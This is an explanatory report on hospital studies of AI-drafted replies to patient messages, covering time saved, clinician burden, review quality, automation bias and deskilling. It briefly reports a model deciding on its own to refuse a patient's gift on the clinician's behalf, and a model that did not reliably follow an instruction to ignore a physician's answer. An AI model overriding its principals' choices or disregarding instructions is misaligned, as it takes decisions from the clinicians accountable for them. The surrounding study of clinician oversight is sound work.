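Clinicians who used a draft saved 14 seconds of writing but spent 19 more reading. The total was 153 seconds against 157, a difference that could easily be chance (P = .69). Those who opened a draft and discarded most of it took the longest, at 171 seconds, and they outnumbered those who kept it.

These groups were not randomly assigned, so the comparison is rough. Clinicians presumably keep the draft when the question is easy, and easy questions take less time anyway. That bias favors the drafts, but their time advantage was still only four seconds.

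When clinicians kept at least a tenth of the draft, the whole reply took 117 seconds if the draft had at most 42 words and 198 seconds if it had more than 78. Longer drafts probably answered harder questions, but they also contain more to check. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), one researcher guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when doctors edit less than 30 percent of the text.

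At NYU, replies that began with a draft did take about 7 percent less time, a median of 331 seconds against 355 for other replies. The team warns that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled this saving, and a rough calculation shows how easily that happens. A clinician who sees 100 drafts and uses 19 saves 19 × 24 seconds, or 456 seconds. If she spends six seconds looking at each of the other 81 before rejecting it, she loses 486 seconds. Drafts for messages that need no reply add to the loss.

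At Stanford, the average time from opening a message to sending the reply went from 260 seconds to 268, a difference that could again be due to chance. Yet 12 of the clinicians' 13 survey comments about time were positive, and one person wrote that the tool saved a lot of time compared with starting from scratch. The logged times are imperfect, since a clinician may open a message and then take a phone call. Still, the gap between the logs and the clinicians' impressions is a reason to be careful with studies that rely only on self-reports, such as a Boston simulation in which radiation oncologists reported working more efficiently.

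### Why the work can feel lighter

Before and after the five weeks, Garcia and colleagues also had clinicians rate the mental effort of their work in the record system, on a four-question form scored from 0 to 100, and their work exhaustion, scored from 0 to 4. The average mental effort score fell from 61 to 47, and the average exhaustion score from 1.95 to 1.62. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern across 35 studies of drafting tools, in which time savings were inconsistent but many clinicians felt less burdened.

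Editing a text may take as long as writing one and still be less tiring, because the hard part of a reply is often getting started. One Stanford clinician said the tool had helped with "cognitive work that I hadn't ever realized I was doing", meaning the work of putting medical knowledge into words for a patient. A San Diego doctor liked that it added empathy "without me taking time to type it all out". Time logs do not measure either kind of effort. In a study by Yan and colleagues, summarized by Hu and colleagues, 72 percent of the primary care clinicians surveyed believed that drafts could reduce their mental load, while 41 percent believed they could cut inbox time.

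This relief has a drawback that the clinicians' surveys could not measure. The Vanderbilt students' complaint about effort applies here too, because the messages that are hardest to write kindly are often those where effort matters most.

The Stanford numbers are weaker evidence for the explanation than they first appear. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group to show whether task load would have fallen anyway between early summer and August. The researchers acknowledge that novelty and the clinicians' awareness of being in a study may have improved the scores. The results by type of clinician raise a further doubt because the column for drafts used covers everyone in each group, while the task load scores come only from those who answered the surveys.

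| Stanford group | Drafts used per person in five weeks | Task load before | Task load after | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians and advanced practice clinicians | 9.9 | 59.1 | 50.8 | 30 |
| Primary care nurses | 5.0 | 54.8 | 43.9 | 5 |
| Primary care pharmacists | 5.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 | 7 |
| Gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice clinicians | 1.1 | 64.7 | 48.5 | 21 |
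| Gastroenterology nurses | 45.0 | 63.7 | 42.8 | 10 |

The gastroenterology physicians used about one draft each in five weeks, and their task load scores fell by 16 points. Primary care physicians used nine times as many drafts, but their scores fell by only 8 points. Using one draft cannot have made five weeks of inbox work that much easier. The physicians who answered the survey may have used more drafts than their colleagues, or seeing a draft may help even when a clinician writes her own reply. But something else is at least as likely to have lowered the scores, such as lighter summer clinics or the pleasure of trying something new.

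The San Diego trial had control groups, which Stanford's lacked, but it did not measure burden. UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician Patient Communication* still credits the drafts with relieving cognitive burden. That claim rests on survey comments, which were divided. One doctor who would recommend the tool called it "net even" because most drafts needed editing. Another said it created more work. A trial with San Diego's design and Stanford's questionnaires would settle whether the drafts relieve burden, and would do so fairly cheaply.

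### What clinicians kept and what they rewrote

Tai-Seale and colleagues published three pairs of drafts and sent replies, and the doctor kept the friendly opening in all of them. Two of the pairs are the ones about the sore elbow and the weight-loss drug. In the third, the doctor sent the draft's first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. The elbow reply was 59 words long, down from 103 in the draft, and the weight-loss reply was 173, up from 160. The weight-loss draft also promised that the doctor would add a recent vaccination to the chart, but the reply said that they could do it when the patient came in.

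Three examples chosen by the researchers do not prove a habit. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues that measured how long different edits take. It supports the pattern, because the edits that took the most time concerned the substance of a message. Edits to clinical interpretation, where the doctor changes the explanation of what a symptom or result means, took the most time per message. Edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent.

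Only a clinician can correct an interpretation, so the time spent on those edits is unavoidable if a clinician is to answer at all. Scheduling edits look easier to reduce, because drafts often get scheduling wrong when they lack information the hospital has. One San Diego doctor complained that the drafts always recommended an appointment, in a clinic where many patients had several illnesses and difficult lives and needed help urgently. Another doctor was grateful for the same tendency, because clinicians sometimes feel pressure to resolve by message problems they ought to examine in person. Better access to the clinic's calendar would address the first doctor's complaint only if the clinic had free appointments.

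Two examples from Colorado show how much the drafts depend on the information given to the model. One patient wrote a single line about "knuckle swallow in the morning". GPT-4 correctly interpreted this as swollen knuckles and used the last clinic note to link them to the patient's rheumatoid arthritis. Another patient described a trickle of thin yellowish liquid from one nostril. GPT-4 drafted a reply that mentioned a possible spinal fluid leak and urged an appointment as soon as possible. English and colleagues say this reply might have suited a neurosurgery clinic, but the model had no information about which clinic it was writing for.

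A third patient, discussing a weight-loss drug, asked for an address to send the clinician a holiday gift basket. The model wrote, "I must maintain professional boundaries and cannot accept personal gifts." English and colleagues call this polite draft empathetic and appropriate, but point out that the American Medical Association's ethics code allows gifts in limited circumstances. Whether to accept a patient's gift is a small decision about a relationship, and the model had made it for the clinician.

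At NYU, physicians tended to use shorter drafts with more information in them, while support staff were more receptive to warm ones. At Stanford, tone was the most common subject of survey comments, with 14 negative and 10 positive. Most comments on length were complaints. One clinician, who would normally answer a refill request with a short line such as "Yes, I will send!", got a draft that was almost a whole letter.

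A San Diego doctor reported using the drafts most when covering for colleagues, because those patients were less familiar and did not need such a customized message. This is a sensible use of the tool, but it may mean that the warmest, machine-written sentences go to the patients the doctor knows least, while long-standing patients get shorter ones the doctor wrote. Patients can't tell from the tone who wrote a message.

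### Angry and distressed patients

Clinicians might want a kind first draft when replying to upsetting messages, some of which are openly abusive. A slide in *Automated Response Technology Integrated into EMR and Patient-Physician Communication* (Tai-Seale, 2025) shows a message in which a patient hopes the recipient will spend eternity in hell and adds, "You are an abusive, nasty, cheap person."

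In *Generative artificial intelligence responses to patient messages in the electronic health record* (2024), Baxter, Longhurst, Millen and their colleagues tested whether AI could help reply to patients. According to Hu and colleagues, the team took a random sample of 50 messages with negative sentiment from San Diego's patient records, along with the clinicians' replies, and had GPT-3.5 write its own replies, which were not sent to patients. Two researchers then coded the themes in both sets of replies.

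GPT-3.5's replies were about three times as long as the clinicians'. They also differed in content, the next steps they recommended and how they connected with the patient. Better prompting fixed only some of the problems. The team concluded that the drafts could be useful starting points but could also escalate an emotional exchange.

Three paragraphs of general sympathy will not calm a patient who is furious that nobody at the clinic listens, and an offer to book a visit may infuriate one who is complaining that no visits are available. A clinician who knows what happened can apologize for it specifically in two sentences, but a model working from just the message and a few facts from the chart can offer only a general apology.

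The test used GPT-3.5, the weakest model in any of these hospital studies, and a current model would probably follow an instruction to be brief. The coders also judged the replies without seeing how patients reacted, so the escalation is their prediction. Nobody has yet reported sending drafts to angry patients and counting the angry replies. Until somebody does, a hospital has little reason to offer drafts for its most hostile messages, even though staff most want help with those.

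### Having the tool and using it

The largest study so far covers Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York, which switched on Epic's drafting tool across the organization in December 2024. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) describes the data as 983,154 first responses from 1,542 clinicians to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025. The researchers looked at turnaround time, which is how long the patient waits for an answer. The wait can be hours even when the clinician works on the reply for two minutes.

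After the hospital introduced the tool, turnaround became 8.6 percent longer overall, but it was 29.5 percent shorter when a clinician used the tool for a reply. Two news articles about the study are therefore both accurate, though they appear to contradict each other. Yesil's article leads with slower communication, while Overton's (2026) is headlined *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*.

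The second figure, 29.5 percent, probably depends as much on which messages clinicians used drafts for as on the drafts themselves. Clinicians choose which drafts to use, and at every hospital they reject most of them. Suppose that refill requests wait two hours for a reply and questions about new symptoms wait ten, with or without AI. If clinicians use drafts only for refills, the drafted replies will go out 80 percent sooner than the others, even though the drafts saved no time.

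Sorting cannot explain the 8.6 percent increase in the average wait, because moving messages between the two groups leaves the overall average unchanged. Time spent reading unwanted drafts may have contributed, but a few seconds per message would barely change a wait of several hours. Steady growth in the number of messages is another possible cause, since it would have lengthened the queue with or without AI. This was an observational study at one medical center, so it is hard to separate the tool's effect from other changes in the same months.

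The overall figure is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to pay for drafts, because it would buy the tool for all its clinicians, including those who ignore it. San Diego's trial measured the same thing with a better design, on a much smaller scale, and did not find a saving either. A doctor deciding whether to use a particular draft would want to know the effect of using it. Columbia's 29.5 percent and NYU's 7 percent don't isolate that effect, because the doctors in both studies chose which messages to use drafts for.

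The Columbia researchers also examined whether the drafts reduced after-hours work. Overall, the share of replies sent after hours changed by 0.61 percentage points, which was not significant. Using a draft made an after-hours reply 3.67 points less likely when a patient asked about a test result during the day, but 4.52 points more likely when the patient wrote outside working hours. Yesil suggests that ready-made drafts lead doctors to answer from home by making it easy.

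The after-hours results are tentative because they changed when the researchers defined working hours differently. If they are correct, a hospital could get the daytime benefit without the evening drawback by delaying drafts for messages that arrive at night until the next morning.

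## Whether clinicians' review catches or changes what the draft says

Hospitals that adopted AI drafts relied on clinicians to review them before they were sent. According to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization also recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output. California's disclosure law does not require an AI notice on a message that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed.

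Hospital logs are not much help in judging whether clinicians' review of AI drafts works. They record that a doctor opened a draft and sent a reply a minute later, but not what she would have advised without the draft. To learn that, researchers need replies from the same doctors with and without a draft.

### The Boston simulation

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, collected both kinds of reply at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2023. They used GPT-4 to generate 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a medical background and a question about a symptom, and an oncologist edited these scenarios for realism. GPT-4 also drafted a reply to each question.

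Six radiation oncologists first answered the messages as they would in their clinics, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were clinically acceptable to send. Each doctor handled 26 messages in both stages. Of the 100 messages, 56 each went to two doctors and 44 to one, which gives 156 assessments.

The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. In 120 of the 156 assessments, the doctor felt the draft had made the work more efficient.

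The researchers also measured how far two doctors who answered the same message agreed on its clinical content. They used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chen and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.10 when doctors wrote their own replies and 0.52 when they edited drafts. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that is possible. For example, if two doctors each told half of their patients to come in, they would agree on half of the messages by chance. A kappa of 0.10 would then mean they agreed on 55 percent of messages (0.05 ÷ 0.50), and a kappa of 0.52 would mean they agreed on 76 percent (0.26 ÷ 0.50).

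Chen and colleagues list greater consistency among the possible benefits. But clinicians who copy from the same draft will agree with each other whether or not the draft is right, so it matters where the extra agreement came from.

The content of the edited replies appears to have come from GPT-4. Two physicians who had not written any of the replies sorted the content into ten categories. The mix of categories in the edited replies was statistically indistinguishable from that in the drafts (P = .81) but differed significantly from that in the doctors' own replies (P < .0001). GPT-4's drafts were less likely than the doctors' replies to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to say what the doctor would do next. They were more likely to explain the condition at length, suggest self-care and describe what to do if things got worse.

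A tool that hospitals adopted for its tone and speed also influenced the medical advice. The doctors seem to have taken on some of the model's assessments rather than using the drafts only to phrase their own better. Chen and colleagues ask how far the model is still supporting the doctors' decisions and how far it is making them.

Part of the result may have a more innocent explanation. A doctor may leave in a harmless paragraph about self-care because deleting it takes effort, and a 34-word reply omits plenty that the doctor would be happy to say. This explains what the drafts added better than what they left out, such as an instruction to come in, because a doctor who wanted that instruction had to notice that it was missing.

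The study is small, and Hu and colleagues marked it down on two of five quality criteria. All six doctors worked in one specialty, and the patients were invented, so a careless reply would harm no one. The doctors also always wrote their own replies first, which makes the finding more worrying because they had already thought about each message before they saw the draft.

### Why the harm came from misjudged urgency

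Doctors judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1 percent) and a risk of death in one (0.6 percent). Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. Wrong medical facts were a less common cause.

A draft can be dangerous without containing a false fact. Suppose a patient in the middle of chemotherapy writes that she is shivering and has a temperature of 38.5°C. A draft could correctly explain that chemotherapy weakens the body's defenses against infection, then recommend rest and fluids and ask her to call if the fever lasts another day. But a fever during chemotherapy can be an emergency, and she may need antibiotics within hours.

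A doctor who checks that draft for errors can find nothing to correct, because the problem is a missing instruction. She will only notice it if she asks herself how soon the patient needs to be seen. A warm tone may make the omission harder to notice. The prompts UW Health tried all asked for a positive or optimistic reply, and optimism is the wrong response to this message. The Boston study did not test whether tone affects how doctors judge urgency.

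The count of 12 dangerous assessments also does not measure how well review works. The doctors who flagged the drafts were the same ones who edited them, so the count includes only the dangers they noticed while a survey was prompting them to think about safety. Some flags may also concern the same draft, since more than half of the messages were assessed by two doctors.

### Automation bias and anchoring

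Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations for why the edited replies resembled the drafts. Clinicians may have checked the AI's output too little (automation bias), or they may have stayed close to the first answer they saw, even while adjusting it (anchoring).

Hospitals need different remedies for automation bias and anchoring. A doctor with automation bias skims the draft and sends it, so a rule that she must check every line might help. More careful proofreading doesn't help a doctor who is anchored. She may check every line, correct the dose and shorten the ending, and still accept the draft's assumption that the patient can wait until next week.

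AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, adds a third problem, automation complacency. People monitor a system less carefully when it is usually right, and so are more likely to miss its rare mistakes. By this reasoning, clinicians would review drafts less carefully as the drafts improved. AHRQ also notes that automation bias gets worse under time pressure and heavy workloads, which are the reasons hospitals want AI drafts.

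### Physicians who received wrong advice

Experiments that plant errors, which the Boston researchers did not do, can measure more directly what doctors do with bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

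Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was also correct more often, by 18.3 points after adjustment.

Those averages understate the effect of the errors because they include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the 14-point overall difference would be about 28 points on the other three. The averages also include people who didn't look at the advice. Only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

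The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left the physicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Wrong AI advice pushed their diagnostic accuracy significantly below the level they reached on their own. Correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, according to the review, but the figure probably refers to the odds, since a probability can only rise tenfold if it starts at 10 percent or less.

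Experience helps clinicians catch errors, though less than one might hope. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
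|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the very experienced radiologists scored less than three points higher than the beginners. A hospital that judged its reviewers on ordinary days, when most suggestions are right, would see little difference between them.

Reviewers may also be unable to tell when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy had not changed. They knew that the AI had changed their minds, but those who became less accurate did not seem to know that the change was for the worse.

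These experiments concern diagnosis rather than replies to patients. In all but the Pakistani trial, the participants either were students or were not evaluating a language model's advice. But deciding how soon a patient needs to be seen is a diagnostic judgment, and errors in that judgment were the most common kind in the Boston drafts.

### How much professionals check

Clinicians probably take more care in an hour-long laboratory task than in their everyday work. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. Of these, 56 used a chatbot at least weekly for clinical documents, most often ChatGPT and most often for referral or discharge letters.

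These regular users said they checked an average of 70.3 percent of the AI's outputs line by line before putting them into the record. Nearly two thirds of them (36 of 56) had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if left uncorrected. On average, they rated their trust in the accuracy of AI text at 44 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Users who trusted the output more checked less of it (a correlation of −0.31). Those who had encountered a serious error said they checked 74.1 percent of outputs, compared with 63.5 percent for the others. The researchers suggest that encountering an error makes people more careful. Equally, people who check more may find more errors, in which case some of the 20 users who had never seen a serious error had missed one.

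The 70 percent is self-reported and probably generous. It may also be less alarming than it sounds, because a doctor might check a discharge summary line by line and skim a translated form letter, and the survey could not distinguish sensible choices like these from carelessness. Fewer than half of the people the hospital invited took part. The survey also covered mostly documents for other clinicians, who are more likely than patients to spot a mistake.

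Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used a language model to look for errors in real AI-drafted replies to 1,570 patient messages at Stanford from late 2024 and early 2025, with similar past exchanges for comparison. The model found an average of 0.27 errors in the 132 drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded, so clinicians tended to reject the drafts with more errors.

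Clinicians most reliably rejected drafts with visible faults, such as an incomplete answer, another patient's data, the wrong name in the greeting or a lack of empathy. Missed escalations of care, where the draft should have sent the patient for more urgent help, were slightly more common among the errors in the drafts clinicians used than in those they didn't use, by 1.1 percentage points. The researchers take this as confirmation of their prediction that clinicians would miss subtle clinical errors.

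That fits the Boston finding, but the numbers are too small to add much to it. The used drafts contained 36 errors, so one error more or less could produce the whole difference. The researchers also checked the drafts, not the replies that clinicians sent, and a clinician who used a draft may have added the missing warning.

Human checking works far better on speech-recognition notes. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes up consultations, cites a study in which checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Clinicians also correct the substance of notes that language models write. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, an analysis of 200 consultations, found that they most often changed orders such as lab tests (40.0 percent), symptoms (30.3 percent)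 and prescriptions (27.3 percent). They changed language style much less often (7.2 percent).

This is probably because the clinician was in the room, so she remembers what the patient said and can compare the note with it. A doctor reviewing a reply to a portal message has only the patient's few lines and whatever she looks up. Even in consultation notes, according to O'Kane and colleagues, omissions are particularly hard to catch, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

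### What review needs in order to work

In one simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-written consultation note. San Diego's doctors typically spent about half a minute reading a portal message with its draft and another minute writing. A reply is much shorter than a note, but 30 seconds is little time to read both texts, open the chart and consider what the draft has missed. Spending longer on review would reduce the time the tool saves, which was already close to zero.

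Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, describes the result as "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, summarizes legal scholar Nicholson Price's proposal that hospitals and regulators give reviewers clear and limited roles, with training and continued monitoring. For portal messages, a hospital could require doctors to state how soon the patient needs to be seen before the message can be sent. That would take a few seconds and address the most common cause of harm in the Boston study.

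Reviewers should arguably form their own judgment before they see the draft, so that it doesn't anchor them. This is the condition researchers have tested most directly. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 American physicians to diagnose written cases with a customized GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other committed to an answer first and could then revise it.

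Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85 percent and those who answered before seeing it scored 82 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians without AI scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95 percent interval 1.1 to 16).

The trial didn't test whether judging first protects physicians against wrong advice, although its result looks unfavorable to judging first. The AI alone scored 87 percent, better than the physicians without it, so following it early usually worked well. Judging first should help when the AI is wrong, but the researchers planted no errors. In 8 percent of the cases where physicians had answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after they consulted the AI.

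Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on physicians' answers. In a sample of cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48 percent of cases when it saw the physician's answer first, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. The researchers had told the model to ignore the physician's answer, but it did not reliably do so. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion therefore has to keep the physician and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both have finished.

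For portal messages, a simpler solution is the order that Howcroft and colleagues proposed, in which the doctor decides first and the model works only on the tone. The draft then contains no separate clinical opinion to anchor her. Barone and colleagues' models did well at this kind of rewriting, though they had reference pages. The model could still add advice that she never gave, so she would have to read the reply, but she would know what it was supposed to say.

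The reviewer also needs the chart, as does the model. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, the drafting model could see a patient's medications but not the clinic notes. Raters assessed how 139 drafts answering general messages gathered information, and found weaknesses in 52 and strengths in 42. One common weakness was failing to ask appropriate follow-up questions. A doctor who reads only the message and the draft hasn't seen the notes either. She can supply what the draft lacks only if she knows the patient or opens the notes. Stoiacovici and colleagues similarly recommend checking a draft against the source record instead of judging whether it sounds plausible.

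Finally, a reviewer must be free to reject the AI's output. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's assessment may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but it is easier than overriding it. A doctor who overrides it must document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

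Rejecting a draft reply is much easier, since the doctor can press "Start Blank Reply" and nobody asks why. It would become harder if a hospital set targets for using drafts, or if it gave doctors more patients on the assumption that drafts save time, leaving them too little time to write their own replies.

### Measures that researchers have tested

Training alone does not seem to be enough to prevent automation bias, since all the physicians in the Pakistani trial had received 20 hours of training. The medical education review reports that explaining the AI's reasoning doesn't consistently reduce this bias either, and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

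Warnings worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

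That is a worthwhile gain, roughly half the size of the loss that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models. It may be smaller in practice, because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, and nothing made the other three models likely to repeat them. When a model makes its own mistake, for instance because the patient left out an important symptom, other models reading the same message may well make it too. The traffic light would then be green, and the doctor would have even less reason to look again.

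The Stanford team's automatic error checker was tested on 100 portal drafts in which a physician had labelled the errors. When given past exchanges for comparison, the checker found 58 percent of the errors, and 44 percent of its flags were correct. It missed many violations of the clinic's own procedures, which are often unwritten, and flagged clear instructions as ambiguous. A clinician using such a tool would still have to find many of the errors herself and dismiss more than half of the warnings.

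Some doctors think the effort is misplaced. According to Medical Economics, an essay in JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also outperforms the two together, so a doctor's oversight could make care worse. Everett and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since no group of physicians outscored the AI. Models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4.

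But written cases give the model all the relevant facts in order, which patients don't do. A patient who is frightened or embarrassed may mention the important symptom last or not at all, so someone has to think to ask about it. Before a hospital stops reviewing the model's drafts, it would need evidence that the model judges urgency from an ordinary patient's message better than a doctor who has the chart open and enough time to read it.

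## Loss of skill: the colonoscopy study and the evidence on communication

Human review works best when the reviewer could have written a good reply herself. If relying on drafts slowly takes that ability away, her reviews will get worse over the years, and so will what she says to patients when she has no draft. This is deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the task that kept it in practice. The most direct medical evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, which has little to do with writing to patients, but the research shows what good evidence of lost skill would look like and how easily other effects can be mistaken for it.

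### The Polish study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. It is a measure of skill, and endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers. The AI tools analyze the video as the doctor works and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

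Four Polish centers began using such a tool at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date of the appointment determined whether the AI was on or off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each center after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

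| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the tool arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the tool arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 patients, but they found them in 145. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

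Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, and that he suspected over-reliance on AI. The colonoscopy paper suggests that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. It cites an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both findings suggest that reduced attention is the cause. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, but they could easily start looking less carefully.

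### Other explanations for the fall

The doctors were also much busier after the tool arrived. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers could take more patients off their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, which excludes the first 100 at each center. A doctor with a longer list may search less carefully whether or not she has ever used AI. Doctors search while withdrawing the camera, so withdrawal times would have helped to show whether they were rushing, but the researchers had no data on them.

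The patients may have changed as well. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The bigger problem is that the researchers did not know why 37 percent of the patients had come for an examination, and the reason strongly affects how often polyps are found. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56 percent of Norwegian patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, against 30 percent of those with symptoms. A modest shift in the reasons for referral could therefore move the rate by several percentage points, and a statistical model cannot adjust for reasons that nobody recorded.

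The fall was also very uneven. The two centers with the highest rates beforehand dropped from 39.7 to 27.6 percent and from 29.4 to 21.0, while the other two went from 22.9 to 19.0 and from 21.7 to 20.9. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Doctors who find more may also have more skill to lose. The five women among the 19 endoscopists account for about two thirds of the missing detections. Their rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4, which could easily be chance.

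The 25.3 percent on AI days also fits the deskilling explanation poorly. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If the doctors had lost only some of their unassisted skill, AI should have brought them back to at least the old 28.4 percent. They stayed below it, though that difference could be chance. Haste or a different mix of patients would produce this pattern by lowering detection with or without AI, and so would a loss of skill large enough to outweigh the AI's help. The researchers instead conclude that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit because using it had already weakened the doctors in the comparison group.

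### Studies that found no loss

The Norwegian trial is better suited to testing whether a loss of skill lasts. Thirteen endoscopists at three clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers had removed it. The six experienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it. For the seven less experienced endoscopists, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. AI helped the less experienced group while they used it, and neither group was measurably worse after it was removed than before it was introduced.

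For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's was 0.69, so the Norwegian result just about rules out a lasting loss of that size. Both findings can still be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days of the same weeks, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian study also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small growths, the Norwegian measure would not have detected the same lapse.

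In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI held steady after the tool arrived, and the doctors who already detected the most improved faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) followed six endoscopists who had finished training, and those who had trained with AI did better on their own afterward. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study.

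### How far the result carries over to writing

The Polish study supports the fairly narrow claim that experienced people who get used to help may take less care when they don't have it, and that this can happen within months. A clinician used to drafts that supply kind sentences might likewise write more curtly without one. That would be a change of habit, which she could probably reverse by noticing it.

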